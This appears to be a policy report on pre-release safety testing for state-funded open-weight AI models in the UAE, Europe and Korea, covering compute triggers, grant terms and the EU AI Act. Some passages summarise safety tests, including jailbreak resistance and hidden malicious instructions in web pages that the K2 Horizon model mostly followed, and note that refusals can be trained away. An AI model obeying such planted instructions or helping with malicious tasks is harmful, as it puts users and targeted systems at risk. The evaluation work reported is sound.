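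The staff also doubt that American technology is safe with G42, citing its past partnerships with Huawei and press reports that, according to US intelligence, G42 technology helped China improve its missiles. Other critics worry that G42 could rent its computing power to Chinese customers, as Mattone (2026) reported in *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese*. Diversion is common elsewhere. Alvarez & Marsal cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that smugglers had brought the equivalent of about 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into mainland China by the end of 2025.

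Defenders say G42 has changed and the alternative is worse. The company removed its Huawei equipment before Microsoft invested, and Helberg said that to the best of his knowledge, after thorough checks, it had cut its Chinese ties. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, called the UAE and G42 a critical partner at Davos in January 2026, according to G42 (2026). Alvarez & Marsal argue that if American companies do not equip the Gulf's data centres, others will. They note that Huawei extended its AI cloud service to nine more countries in April 2026, including the UAE. This argument is reasonable for chips, but it also suggests a limit on what Washington can ask for, since each new condition makes the Chinese offer more attractive.

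The criticism most relevant to safety terms is the Senate staff's objection that G42, as owner of the planned monitoring framework, can define rules that serve its own interest in buying chips. Both governments helped develop the Regulated Technology Environment, and Al Otaiba promised outside validation, so G42 is not simply assessing itself. However, outsiders have to take this largely on trust until one of the governments publishes the licence conditions or audit results.

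## What an agreement on open model release would have to say

MBZUAI published K2 Horizon on 3 September 2026, eight weeks after the UAE rule took effect. The partnership's public terms did not require the university to test the models before release or to warn either government. The release is a good test case for a clause on open weights because MBZUAI has since described its work in enough detail to calculate which rules would have applied to it.

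### Where MBZUAI trained the models

The institute's K2 Team published its technical report, *K2-Horizon* (2026), in mid-November. It describes the hardware in detail but does not name the site. Each server had eight Nvidia H200 processors, a generation older than the GB300s that the US approved for G42. The team shared the machines with other users and copied its checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training) to Amazon's cloud storage.

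The servers could have been in Abu Dhabi, where G42 already had licensed Nvidia chips, or in the US, where the institute has a laboratory in Silicon Valley. Its director, Hector Liu, is one of the report's two contact authors. MBZUAI said at the launch that its three offices place frontier model development "in the UAE", but that describes the organisation, not the location of a data centre.

The UAE rule and G42's security environment cover only chips in the UAE or on their way there. If MBZUAI rented its H200s in California or France, the project required no chip exports to the UAE, and BIS had no licence to attach a condition to. A developer can also train in one country and publish from another, and it can read the terms before choosing a country. A release condition tied to chips in the UAE would mostly give developers a reason to train elsewhere, so the clause has to bind the developer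 wherever it trains.

### What MBZUAI tested

At launch, very little safety information was public. The Hugging Face page for a compressed version of the largest model, IFM's *K2-Horizon-375B-A23B-FP8*, listed 18 capability scores and no safety results. The safety results came in the November report, about ten weeks after the weights. The team describes a safety check as the last step of development, so it may well have run the tests before launch, but no outsider could have acted on the results in time.

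In the first set of tests, each model answered questions from 88 safety benchmarks, and an OpenAI model graded 16,458 answers per model. The largest K2 Horizon model scored 0.976 out of 1 for refusing plainly harmful requests, but only 0.760 on requests for help with cyberattacks. Its score for resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals, was 0.918, down from its predecessor's 0.967, but it refused fewer harmless requests.

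The second set had 311 tasks in which the model acted as an agent, using a browser, files and code in a sealed environment. In the 254 malicious tasks, it gave no usable help 58.3 percent of the time, compared with 71.6 percent for GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model. When the testers hid malicious instructions in a web page or file, it fully refused in one of 40 cases. The team calls this "shallow safety", meaning that the model reacts to the words used in an attack but often fails to detect the effects of its own actions.

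MBZUAI deserves credit for publishing such unflattering numbers. But the chat tests assume an ordinary chat user who never adapts to the model's answers, and the team warns that this probably makes the scores optimistic. Someone who downloads the weights can train the refusals away. They may not need to, because MBZUAI also published 380 checkpoints from every stage of training, and the early ones presumably refuse less. A government deciding whether publication is safe needs to know what the model can do once the refusals are gone, which refusal scores don't measure.

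Four further benchmarks concerned the UAE. The model refused 99.5 percent of harmful requests about Emirati government bodies, members of the royal family, charities and infrastructure. MBZUAI can therefore test for a national concern when it wants to, and other governments could use an agreement to ask it to test for theirs.

### A clause and whom it binds

A minimal clause might read:

> The UAE will ensure that no covered developer publishes the weights of a covered model, wherever the developer trained it, until the agreed testers have had 30 days to test the model and have found that its risk is below the agreed level.

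The 30 days are a placeholder. Almost every other term needs a definition, starting with "covered developer".

A list of the developers covered, by name, is easiest to check. It could start with TII, MBZUAI and G42, but it would soon go out of date. MBZUAI's Institute of Foundation Models is less than two years old, and Jais 3 came partly from Inception42, a company that few negotiators would have thought to list in 2025. A general category, such as any body that the state owns, controls or mainly funds, lasts longer but invites disputes about who belongs to it. The clause could use both, naming the obvious developers and covering the rest with the general category.

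The clause should name grantees explicitly. When BIS gave Emirati agencies licence-free access, it excluded state-owned corporations, contractors and grantees. That was a cautious way to limit a privilege, but the same exclusion in a clause that imposes a duty would exempt the developers that matter most. The clause should also cover a developer's foreign offices and subsidiaries. Otherwise, a developer barred from publishing a model from Abu Dhabi could publish it through its Silicon Valley laboratory. A joint project should be covered if any one of its partners is.

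The wording "publishes the weights" is too narrow for a fully open developer. Besides the final models, MBZUAI released 21.6 terabytes of training data and 17 code repositories, which it calls a complete recipe for reproducing the models. If the largest model failed its test and only its weights were withheld, anyone with the recipe and perhaps two million hours of H200 time could still rebuild something close to it. The clause would also have to require the developer to hold back checkpoints, compressed versions and the decisive parts of the data and code until the test is over.

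### Triggers based on computing power

The simplest trigger is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. A common estimate is 6 × active parameters × training tokens. A token is a piece of text about as long as a short word, and active parameters are those the model uses for each token. The 6 comes from about two operations per active parameter to process a token, plus about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter.

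Training the largest K2 Horizon model took about 2.4 × 10^24 operations, based on the technical report's figures of 23.59 billion active parameters, 15.1 trillion tokens in the main training and 1.9 trillion in a later stage. This estimate is better than the roughly 2.8 × 10^24 obtained from 23 billion active parameters and an assumed 20 trillion tokens. Supervised fine-tuning adds about 2 percent. The table applies the same formula to all six models, leaving out fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

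| K2 Horizon model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Share of 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 375B | 23.6 billion | 17.0 trillion | 2.4 × 10^24 | 24% |
| 32B | 32.2 billion | 23.8 trillion | 4.6 × 10^24 | 46% |
| 36B | 4.7 billion | 23.8 trillion | 6.7 × 10^23 | 7% |
| 7B | 6.9 billion | 23.8 trillion | 9.9 × 10^23 | 10% |
| 3.7B | 3.8 billion | 23.8 trillion | 5.4 × 10^23 | 5% |
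| 0.9B | 0.9 billion | 5.6 trillion | 3.0 × 10^22 | 0.3% |

A trigger of 10^25 operations, the figure in the EU's AI Act, would not have covered any model in the family, since all of them together used only 9.2 × 10^24. To reach 10^25 on the same data, MBZUAI would need a model with about 98 billion active parameters, roughly four times as many as its largest has now. One ambitious successor could do that, but a trigger of 10^26 looks remote for MBZUAI because it is about 40 times the compute of its largest model.

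The table also shows that compute is only a loose guide to ability. The 32B model took nearly twice as much compute as the stronger 375B model. The 36B model took about a seventh as much as the 32B, yet *K2-Horizon* puts their averages on seven benchmarks at 89.4 and 89.5. Any compute threshold between the two would treat them differently despite their nearly equal scores.

The parties would also have to agree on how to count training compute. vLLM's *K2 Horizon 375B*, a guide to running the model, gives 26.67 billion active parameters, which raises the estimate to 2.7 × 10^24, still below the lower trigger. If the drafters wrote "parameters" instead of "active parameters", the estimate would use all 375 billion and come to 3.8 × 10^25, well over that trigger. The parties would then have to decide whether to include the computing that other models used to write training text, since about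 10 trillion tokens of MBZUAI's training data are synthetic.

### A capability test

A capability test measures what the model can do. Testers would first fine-tune the model so that it stops refusing requests, then check, for example, how much it helps a beginner with a biological weapon or whether it can break into a well-defended network. This measures the danger much more directly, but it costs more and gives no result until the developer has nearly finished the model.

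The testers could instead compare the model with those already available. K2 Horizon would probably pass, since IFM reports that it scored 70.2 percent on a benchmark of command-line tasks, below GLM-5.2's 77.9 percent. A fixed limit on risk would work better as stronger models appear.

The clause could use training compute to decide which models a developer must report to the testers, and the capability test to decide which it may publish. A developer knows its planned compute before training starts, so the clause could require notice of any model above a low threshold, such as 10^24 FLOP. With that threshold, MBZUAI would have had to report its 375B and 32B models but not the 36B model. The clause should therefore also require notice of any model whose benchmark scores match those of a model the developer has had to report.

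### Testing before release

Closed developers worry that outside testers will leak their weights, but a developer that plans to publish its weights risks far less by giving them to testers a month early. The testing equipment is also manageable, since one server with eight H200s can run the largest K2 Horizon model.

Testers could start before training ends. According to *K2-Horizon*, a model gets most of its knowledge in the first stage of training, and the final stages for the 375B model took about 13 days. Testers who received the model before those stages could look for dangerous knowledge while MBZUAI finished training it, then repeat the key tests on the final version.

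Choosing who does the testing is harder. The American institute, CAISI, says it promotes US interests, and Abu Dhabi may suspect it of slowing a competitor. An Emirati regulator would answer to the same leaders as the developer. Each government could name one tester. If the two disagree, an institute from a third country could then decide within a fixed time. Without a deadline, a reluctant tester could block a release by never reporting.

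### Checking and breach

Anyone could easily check that the published model is the one that passed. The testers can record a hash of the files, a short code that changes if anyone alters them, and after the release anyone can compare it with the hash of the published files. Full openness also makes it possible to check the compute, because MBZUAI publishes training logs from which outsiders can recalculate it.

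An undeclared model is a bigger problem, because G42's planned monitoring system might detect a large training run in Abu Dhabi but not one in a rented data centre abroad. A developer could also let the weights leak and call it an accident. The clause would therefore have to require the developer to protect the weights until testing is over, and it would have to treat a leak as a breach unless the developer had met an agreed security standard.

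After a breach, no one can recall the weights. The government could still order the developer to take down its own files, stop updates and hold back any unreleased data and code. Companies that run the model for customers could switch it off, and many casual users would lose access. For K2 Horizon, the launch partners were Compass, Cerebras, Amazon and Nebius. The quickest useful step would be to give other governments the test results so that they can warn the operators of vulnerable systems.

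Penalties would help keep the next release within the agreement's terms. They should start small, because close partners would not believe a threat to cut off all chips over one upload. A first breach could lead to a suspension of the developer's licences, or to a requirement for prior approval of its next few models. If the suspension took effect automatically unless both governments waived it, officials could enforce the clause without having to start a diplomatic quarrel.

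### The nuclear agreement of 2009

The UAE has given up a prestigious technology by agreement with the United States before. US law requires a treaty-like agreement before American companies can export reactors or nuclear fuel to a country. In the agreement that took effect in December 2009, the UAE promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel on its territory, since either activity can produce material for bombs. If the UAE broke the promise, the US could end nuclear cooperation and demand the return of material and equipment.

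Several features would carry over. The UAE had announced the policy itself in 2008, so the agreement confirmed a national decision and did not look like a concession. It also wrote the ban into its own nuclear law. And it obtained a provision allowing it to ask to reopen the agreement if the US later gave another country in the Middle East better terms. A promise on open models would need a similar provision, because Abu Dhabi will not want to wait for test results while Saudi Arabia's Humain publishes freely.

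Other features of the UAE's nuclear agreement would not carry over to open models. The UAE had no enrichment plants to give up and could buy fuel abroad, but it already publishes models and takes pride in them. Enrichment plants are also large, and international inspectors know how to look for them. The enrichment ban covers only activities on Emirati territory, which is reasonable for a plant but would leave out a model trained in California. The right to demand the return of nuclear material has no equivalent for model weights.

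A clause on model release would most resemble the UAE's nuclear commitment if it were narrow. The UAE kept its nuclear power programme but gave up two activities within it. It could likewise keep publishing models and withhold only those that fail a test.

### Microsoft's contract with G42

Microsoft's investment in G42 in April 2024 came with a binding agreement on security and responsible use, which the companies said gave assurances to the US and UAE governments. Its full text is not public. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Reuters the following month that Microsoft could seek financial penalties from G42 through arbitration in London.

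This design has advantages over a treaty. A company that supplies technology every day notices problems sooner than a ministry does, and an arbitration award costs the losing party money without causing a diplomatic crisis. The design also binds the developer directly, so nobody has to argue about whether the developer's conduct is attributable to the state.

Microsoft wants to keep its own technology from leaking, but it has no obvious reason to stop G42 from publishing G42's own models. The two governments would therefore have to make such a term a condition of something Microsoft wants, such as export licences. TII and MBZUAI are not parties to the contract, but their suppliers could sign similar ones with them. Amazon or Cerebras, for instance, could agree to host only models that had passed the agreed test. The developers could still release a failing model on Hugging Face, but they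 would have a commercial reason to pass the test.

### The US rule of January 2025

In its last days, the Biden administration published the first export controls on model weights. The rule required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also covered some weights produced in other countries with advanced chips made using American technology. BIS announced the rule's withdrawal in May 2025, two days before companies would have had to comply with most of it.

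The control's coverage of foreign training is its most useful part. It was tied to the chips wherever they were located, so moving a project from Abu Dhabi to Paris would not have avoided it. A release clause could use the same approach as a fallback for developers not named on any list.

But the rule exempted published weights because BIS judged that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks at the time. It also exempted closed models weaker than the best open one. A powerful open model from Abu Dhabi would therefore have been exempt, and its release would have loosened the controls on American closed models.

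US export law generally does not apply to information that anyone can obtain freely, so a later administration could not restrict open release simply by reviving the old text. But the UAE could promise to restrict open release by its own developers without any change in American law. An agreement is therefore more practical, if the US government wants one.

### Openness as national policy

The main obstacle is that neither government has shown much interest in limiting open models. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for leading American open models and let developers choose between open and closed release. The motive was largely competition with Chinese companies, which publish many of the strongest open models. The reported terms of the White House accord of September 2026 do not change this position, and two of its signatories, Meta and Nvidia, publish model weights.

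An American negotiator would therefore be asking Abu Dhabi to accept a limit that Washington does not impose at home. Some US officials may even welcome K2 Horizon as a friendly country's alternative to Chinese models.

Abu Dhabi's position is at least as firm. Eric Xing, the president of MBZUAI, said at the launch that AI "should be built with the world, not kept from it". In January, WAM's *Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence launches second edition* (2026) had called the university's K2 Think V2 a milestone in the country's technological sovereignty and linked its openness to national objectives. G42 helped to launch that model, so the message does not come only from academics.

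However, the conflict is smaller than the slogans make it look, because the clause would delay every covered release by a month but stop very few. MBZUAI has already accepted a delay in releasing parts of its models. Cornelißen (2026), in *K2 Horizon*, pointed out the day after the launch that the promised training data were missing, and IFM listed the data, training code and intermediate checkpoints as still to come. MBZUAI called the models fully open anyway and published the rest later. Releasing the weights first was the wrong order for safety, but MBZUAI evidently had no objection in principle to a staged release.

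The request would be easier to accept if it applied to both governments. The US also funds open models. In August 2025 the National Science Foundation and Nvidia committed about $150 million to the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, to build fully open models for science. Each government could promise to test the models it funds before they are published. This would not bind Meta or other private companies, so it is consistent with the Action Plan. But it would also leave out some of the strongest open models, and Abu Dhabi could fairly complain that G42 was bound while Meta was not.

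### Leverage after the chips arrive

The US has the most bargaining power before it approves a shipment. If each GB300 performs about 10^15 useful operations a second, a plausible round figure, the 35,000 that the US approved for G42 could repeat the training of the largest K2 Horizon model in about 19 hours. They could reach 10^25 operations in a little over three days and 10^26 in about a month. Once those chips are running, the US cannot prevent the training of a model that size by refusing the next shipment.

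But chips lose their value faster than reactors. A developer that wants to keep up needs new ones every few years, along with spare parts and software. The UAE reportedly expects up to 500,000 a year, so most of what it wants has yet to arrive. Washington could release the chips in batches and make each batch depend on the developers' record since the last one. The first such decision could be the renewal of G42's approval in April 2027.

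Threatening to withhold new chips works best on G42. It would have less effect on MBZUAI, which trained K2 Horizon on older processors and could rent more. But if MBZUAI rents from G42, G42's customer contracts could include the release clause as a condition. The threat hardly applies to TII's small models, and an order from TII's parent council would have more effect.

The threat would also weaken if Chinese chips improved, or if American companies came to depend so much on Emirati money that no administration would dare interrupt the trade. A negotiator should therefore ask for a rule in the UAE's own law, like the one obtained through the nuclear agreement. Emirati officials would then have a duty to enforce the rule even when Washington had nothing left to withhold, although the UAE could repeal it.

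## European public models: grant terms and EU law

The EU already has the kind of law a negotiator would want from the UAE. It applies to anyone who offers a large AI model in the EU, including universities and public bodies. European governments also influence developers by funding them. Apertus, from Switzerland, and OpenEuroLLM, an EU-funded consortium, show how much the law and the funding each affect the decision to publish a model.

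### Who pays for Apertus and who releases it

Much of the support for Apertus is computing time. CSCS, the national supercomputing centre, gave over 10 million GPU hours (each an hour's use of one processor) on its Alps machine, according to Swisscom (2025). The ETH Board, which supervises ETH Zurich, EPFL and four smaller research institutes, also funds the work. Swisscom, a telecoms company majority-owned by the Swiss state, contributes as a partner.

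ETH Zurich, EPFL and CSCS published the first version of Apertus in September 2025 and version 1.5 in July 2026. Three researchers lead the project: Martin Jaggi and Antoine Bosselut of EPFL, and Imanol Schlag of ETH Zurich (CSCS, 2026). Jaggi also sits on a steering committee for the wider Swiss AI Initiative. No public document seems to identify who makes the final decision on a release, and there is no sign that the ETH Board or a minister had to approve one. A promise by the Swiss government would therefore have to bind academics who are used to deciding for themselves what to publish.

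### What the Apertus team tested

The Swiss AI Initiative explained in its technical report that it began its safeguards with the training data because users can train away an open model's refusals. It removed text from websites whose owners had opted out of AI crawling by January 2025, including copies from earlier years. This removed about 8 percent of its English text and 4 percent of its text in other languages. It replaced email addresses and bank account numbers with markers. In nine languages it also dropped the 5 percent of web documents that its software rated most toxic.

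None of these filters targets dangerous knowledge. The toxicity filter was trained on examples of prejudice, violence and abuse, so a neutrally worded paper on growing a pathogen would probably pass. The team designed the filters mainly to comply with the AI Act's rules on data. By the team's own reasoning about open weights, it should have filtered out hazardous biology as well.

On HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, the finished 70-billion-parameter Apertus model complied with 10.3 percent of direct requests and 36.2 percent when testers used existing human-written jailbreaks. The team did not try to make the model resist jailbreaks, leaving that to whoever builds a product with it. That makes sense for the canton of Ticino, which uses Apertus to translate government documents, but a person who downloads the weights to misuse them won't add safeguards.

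The team also ran a safety benchmark in 12 languages and found similar scores across them. None of the 12 is German, French, Italian or Romansh, Switzerland's national languages.

Finally, team members tested the models by hand for help with weapons, medical disinformation and propaganda in less common languages. They saw room for improvement but no issue "that would have warranted the delay of the model release". The people who had built the model therefore decided themselves whether to delay its release, which is the decision a safety agreement would try to influence. Apertus 1.5 added images, audio and better use of software tools, all of which create new ways to misuse a model. CSCS described these features in its announcement but did not mention safety tests.

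### Academic freedom and a Swiss promise

Article 20 of the Swiss constitution guarantees freedom of research and teaching. ETH Zurich and EPFL are federal institutions, but they have their own legal personality and run their own affairs. The government sets strategic objectives for them every few years. A Swiss minister could only ask Schlag to stop a release, whereas TII's parent council in Abu Dhabi could order TII to stop one.

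The Swiss constitution allows restrictions on this freedom if they have a basis in law, serve a public interest and are proportionate. Laboratories in Switzerland, for example, already need permission to work with the most dangerous pathogens. A duty to test large models before publishing them would probably meet these conditions more easily than a ban, because researchers could still publish their findings and nearly all their models. But the duty would need an act of parliament, and opponents could force a referendum on the act with 50,000 signatures.

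If the Swiss government signed a binding agreement before parliament had acted, a release by ETH Zurich or EPFL could put Switzerland in breach even though ministers had no power to prevent it. The two universities may well count as organs of the state under the rules on attribution. A careful government would promise only to propose a law, or to put conditions on its funding.

Funding conditions are quicker. CSCS could require any project that receives several million GPU hours to undergo an outside test. The researchers could refuse the offer, so the condition would restrict them less than an order would. But the Apertus team would have trouble finding as much free computing time elsewhere.

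Switzerland is due to host the next AI summit, which gives its government influence over the agenda and the draft declaration but no new power over its universities. The summit is also a good occasion for the Apertus team to offer a foreign safety institute the weights of Apertus 2.0, due in 2027, a month before publishing them. The government could then ask other state sponsors to arrange the same for their models. This would not require a law or an order, though nobody appears to have announced such a plan.

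### OpenEuroLLM's money, computing time and releases

OpenEuroLLM started work in February 2025 with a budget of €37.4 million, including €20.6 million from the EU's Digital Europe Programme, according to AIwire (2025). Jan Hajič of Charles University in Prague coordinates its 20 partners, and the company AMD Silo AI co-leads the project. The OpenEuroLLM website also lists the universities of Helsinki, Oslo and Turku, the German company Aleph Alpha and several computing centres.

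OpenEuroLLM gets most of its computing time separately. In December 2025 it announced that it had received over 10 million GPU hours on four European public supercomputers, about as much as CSCS gave Apertus (OpenEuroLLM, 2025). Three months later, in the project's review of its first year, Hajič still called computing time for the final models a significant challenge. A project that needs more hours has a reason to accept conditions on them.

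By then the consortium had published datasets and small reference models with 2 billion parameters. OpenEuroLLM released Prelude 9B in December 2026, but had posted unfinished versions on Hugging Face by July, while the supercomputer was still training the model. The consortium quickly checked each version by having it complete four sentences, such as "The capital of France is...", in 36 languages.

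A model of Prelude's size is unlikely to be dangerous. But publishing intermediate versions during training would make it hard to apply any rule that requires a test 30 days before release, because there is no single release date. For a larger model, the funder would have to require tests at set points in training or have the consortium hold back those versions.

### What the EU asked for in return

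OpenEuroLLM's grant seems to come from a call for proposals that the European Commission, the EU's executive, issued in February 2024. The subject, programme and dates fit. The funding rate also fits, since the call covers 50 percent of costs, or 75 percent for small firms, and the EU pays 55 percent of the project's budget.

The call, the European Commission's *Cloud, data and artificial intelligence* (2024), requires the winner to release a model under an open licence and make available "all relevant components", including the weights, the algorithms and anonymised training data. The Commission was much vaguer about risk. It said that "attention should be paid" to the model's security through "appropriate testing procedures" that comply with the AI Act, and it made validation of the model's safety one of seven indicators of success. It did not specify which tests to run, who should run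 them or what result would stop publication.

However, one sentence provided for a European body to license the model to European actors that met certain conditions, "to consider security concerns". That is hard to reconcile with an open licence, yet the consortium published Prelude under Apache 2.0, which lets anyone in the world use it. The final grant agreement may omit the restriction, or the consortium may regard Prelude as an experiment that the restriction does not cover. Still, the sentence shows that the Commission was once willing to pay for a model with limited access.

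Applications closed on 29 May 2024, according to the European Commission's *Making available a high performing open-source European foundation model for fine-tuning* (2024). The EU had joined the Seoul Ministerial Statement only a week earlier, which sharpens the contrast with the grant terms. In that statement, ministers accepted a role in promoting outside evaluation of potentially dangerous models.

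The two texts are compatible if a test only delays a model, but they conflict if the model fails, because the EU requires the consortium to publish the weights. The Commission's standard grant terms allow it to reduce a grant when the recipient does not deliver what it promised. The consortium would therefore risk losing funding if it withheld a dangerous model, while the call does not penalize publishing one. The Commission could correct this in its next call by accepting confidential delivery of the weights when a model fails an agreed test.

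The European Commission has already missed one opportunity to attach safety conditions to its support. In February 2026 it launched the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, a contest to build an open model with at least 400 billion parameters that would "outperform state-of-the-art systems". The winner gets up to 2.5 percent of the capacity of the EU's shared supercomputers for a year, according to the Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026). In June the Commission chose EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn (*Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner*, 2026). Neither announcement mentions a safety test or a reason to withhold the weights. This omission is more serious than it was for OpenEuroLLM because the new model is meant to compete with the world's best.

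### The AI Act's duties for open models

The AI Act puts its duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, which is whoever develops the model and places it on the EU market. A provider can be a public authority, can be based outside the EU, and can offer the model free of charge. The Commission treats uploading a model to a public repository as placing it on the market. The Act's exemption for public authorities outside the EU covers only police and judicial cooperation, according to a guide by the law firm Bird & Bird. ETH Zurich is therefore a provider when it publishes Apertus for European users, as are TII and MBZUAI when they publish Falcon and K2.

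The Act does not apply to models that serve only scientific research. Prelude's unfinished versions might qualify, but Apertus would not, because its makers offer it to companies and governments. The Act also exempts providers of open-source models from some duties, as *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* (2025) explains, unless the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training takes more than 10^25 operations.

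| Duty | Open-source model | Open-source model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a summary of the training data | yes | yes |
| Have a policy on copyright | yes | yes |
| Keep technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model | no | yes |
| Test the model and reduce systemic risks | no | yes |
| Report serious incidents and protect the model from theft | no | yes |

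The provider of an ordinary open model therefore has to respect copyright but doesn't have to find out whether the model could help someone build a weapon. Every European public model so far seems to be in this group. Training the largest Apertus model took 6.74 × 10^24 operations, about two-thirds of the threshold, and training Prelude took about 5 percent of the threshold.

Apertus 2.0 could soon cross the threshold. Training the largest Apertus model used about 6 million GPU hours, and the Swiss AI Initiative has more than 20 million a year, according to EPFL's *A language model built for the public good*. At the same efficiency, training a model at the threshold would take about 9 million. EUROPA's model could cross it too, depending on how many of its parameters it uses at a time. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its abilities are comparable to those of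 models above it.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce them for new models a year later, and will gain it in 2027 for models that were already on the market, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Apertus came out a month after the duties began, so it counts as new.

The Commission can now demand documents, test a model itself, and order a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. It can also fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. €15 million would be 40 percent of OpenEuroLLM's budget. Under the Commission's guidelines, the provider in a consortium is usually the coordinator, so Charles University, which coordinates OpenEuroLLM, could have to pay the fine.

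The Commission does not appear to have announced a case against any publicly funded developer yet. These powers are only a few months old, and the projects have few duties to breach.

Even vigorous enforcement would leave two weaknesses. First, a withdrawal order comes too late for an open model, so protection depends mainly on the duty to test before release. Second, the Commission is judging projects that it funds. The AI Office, which supervises these models, belongs to the department that manages much of the EU's spending on AI. The Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, and doing so for EUROPA would be wise.

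### The code of practice

Providers can show that they comply with the Act by signing a voluntary code. In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 developers as signatories, plus xAI, which had signed only the safety chapter. No university or public research project was among them. ETH Zurich, EPFL, Charles University and OpenEuroLLM had not signed, nor had TII, MBZUAI or G42. The makers of the Portuguese model Amalia had not signed either. The News International's *Portugal debuts first open-source AI model as Europe pushes for tech sovereignty* reports that universities built Amalia with €5.5 million of EU recovery funds.

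These absences are probably weak evidence about the projects' attitude to safety. The code's safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, so signing would not have required any further tests of Apertus or Prelude. Signing mainly reduces the paperwork needed to prove compliance, and developers of open models below the threshold have little compliance to prove.

Two of the companies on the list take part in public projects. Aleph Alpha is a partner in OpenEuroLLM, though its signature covers only models it provides itself. Domyn's signature matters more because Domyn leads EUROPA. If Domyn is the provider and the model has systemic risk, the company will have to define in advance which risks it would accept, give the AI Office a report on the model by the time of release, and go ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable. Outside evaluators would normally have to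 test the model too. No state-funded developer in Abu Dhabi has accepted obligations this extensive under a text backed by a regulator.

### Whether the Act makes Seoul redundant

For a model with systemic risk, the Act covers nearly everything the Seoul texts left out. It sets out the developer's duties regardless of who owns the developer, and it provides for a regulator and fines. The provider still judges which risks are acceptable, subject to the Commission's review. An official in Brussels who wanted to delay EUROPA's model would cite the Act and have no reason to mention the Seoul texts.

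The Act does not require tests for dangerous abilities in models below the threshold. The Seoul ministers described severe risk by what a model can do, whatever its size, so their statement in principle covers a small model that is unusually good at biology, but it places no duty on the developer. For such models, the EU's signature is useful mainly as an argument about spending. The Commission has accepted a role in promoting outside evaluation, so it should find it hard to explain why it does not require one from the developers it pays.

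The signature also keeps the EU in discussion with countries where its regulators cannot easily enforce EU law. The Act formally applies to MBZUAI, but collecting a fine from an Emirati university would be difficult, and an order to remove K2 Horizon from the European market would not affect downloads elsewhere.

Switzerland has no vote on the EU AI Act, but the Apertus team built its data filters partly to comply with it, because the team wanted Europeans to be able to use the model. Switzerland's signature at Seoul apparently had no such influence on the release. So far, the Act has influenced only the model's data. If Apertus 2.0 crosses the threshold, its makers will have to test it for systemic risks and report to the AI Office, even though the Swiss government has never agreed to either duty.

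The Swiss government's own plans do not fill the gap. The government signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI in March 2025 and intends to ratify it. The convention is binding, but it concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and it largely excludes research on systems not yet available for use, the stage at which a test would have to happen. For an Apertus model below the EU threshold, the government can still attach conditions to funding and computing time, and cite its Seoul signature as a reason.

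## Asian programmes: Korea, Singapore and China

South Korea's science ministry attaches conditions to the computing time it provides, as European funders could, and expels teams that fall short. Singapore funds a developer that mostly adapts other developers' models. China supports several open developers but signed none of the government texts at Seoul. A negotiator can infer little about any of these programmes from a signature unless the government also has practical leverage over the developer and the developer controls what is dangerous in the model.

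### Korea's elimination rounds

In August 2025 South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT chose five consortia to build sovereign models. The Korea Times' *5 consortia selected to carry out Korea's national AI foundation model project* (2025) reports that the ministry praised them for planning to build their models from scratch. The ministry has changed the group of consortia three times since.

| Date | Decision | Teams afterwards |
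|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | chose the first five | Naver Cloud, Upstage, SK Telecom, NC AI, LG AI Research |
| January 2026 | dropped Naver Cloud and NC AI | Upstage, SK Telecom, LG AI Research |
| February 2026 | added Motif Technologies | Upstage, SK Telecom, LG AI Research, Motif |
| August 2026 | dropped Motif | Upstage, SK Telecom, LG AI Research |

The January round is the most instructive for safety because the ministry enforced a condition on how teams build their models. The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026) reports that the ministry removed Naver Cloud, one of the country's largest internet companies, after ruling that its model was not independent enough. The company had used an image encoder, the part of a model that turns pictures into numbers, with weights from Alibaba's Qwen. The ministry could enforce a condition on safety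 testing in the same way.

The prize is mainly computing power. After the August 2026 round, the ministry promised the three remaining teams 1,000 Nvidia B200 processors, according to Asia Business Daily's *Government* (2026). The next decision is due about six months after that round. If each B200 performs about 10^15 useful operations a second, 1,000 of them could reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations in just under four months. If the teams have to share the 1,000, each would need almost a year, though all three can add processors of their own.

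In the August round, the ministry awarded up to 40 points for benchmarks, 35 for experts' judgements and 25 for users' judgements (Asia Business Daily, *Motif Scores High on AAII Benchmark but Eliminated in Second Evaluation*, 2026). Kim (2026) reported 70.6 points for SK Telecom, 69.9 for Upstage, 69.0 for LG and 65.8 for Motif, which had done best on a global benchmark but worse with experts and users. Only 1.6 points separated first place from third, so a safety test worth five points could decide which team leaves in February 2027. But the ministry says it sets the criteria in consultation with the teams, so they could argue for an easy test.

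The first round of Korea's programme already tested safety as part of a state benchmark that also covered mathematics, knowledge, long texts and reliability, and SK Telecom's A.X K1 tied for first place with 9.2 out of 10, according to Entrepreneur's *SKT Consortium Advances to Phase 2 of Sovereign AI Foundation Model Project*. If a team gets one combined mark, it can make up for weak safety with strong mathematics, so a safety condition would need its own pass mark.

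### Publication before evaluation

By 31 July 2026, all four teams in the second round had posted their models' weights on Hugging Face. 서 (2026) compared the models and their licences in *750B 초거대부터 최대 처리 토큰 수 100만개까지…'독파모 4강' 스펙 비교*.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Commercial use |
|---|---|---|---|
| LG's K-EXAONE 2.0 | 750 billion | 37 billion | yes, under Apache 2.0 |
| SK Telecom's A.X K2 | 688 billion | 33 billion | yes, under Apache 2.0 |
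| Motif 3 Beta | 314 billion | 13 billion | only with written permission |
| Upstage's Solar Open 2 | 250 billion | 15 billion | yes, if derived models carry the name Solar |

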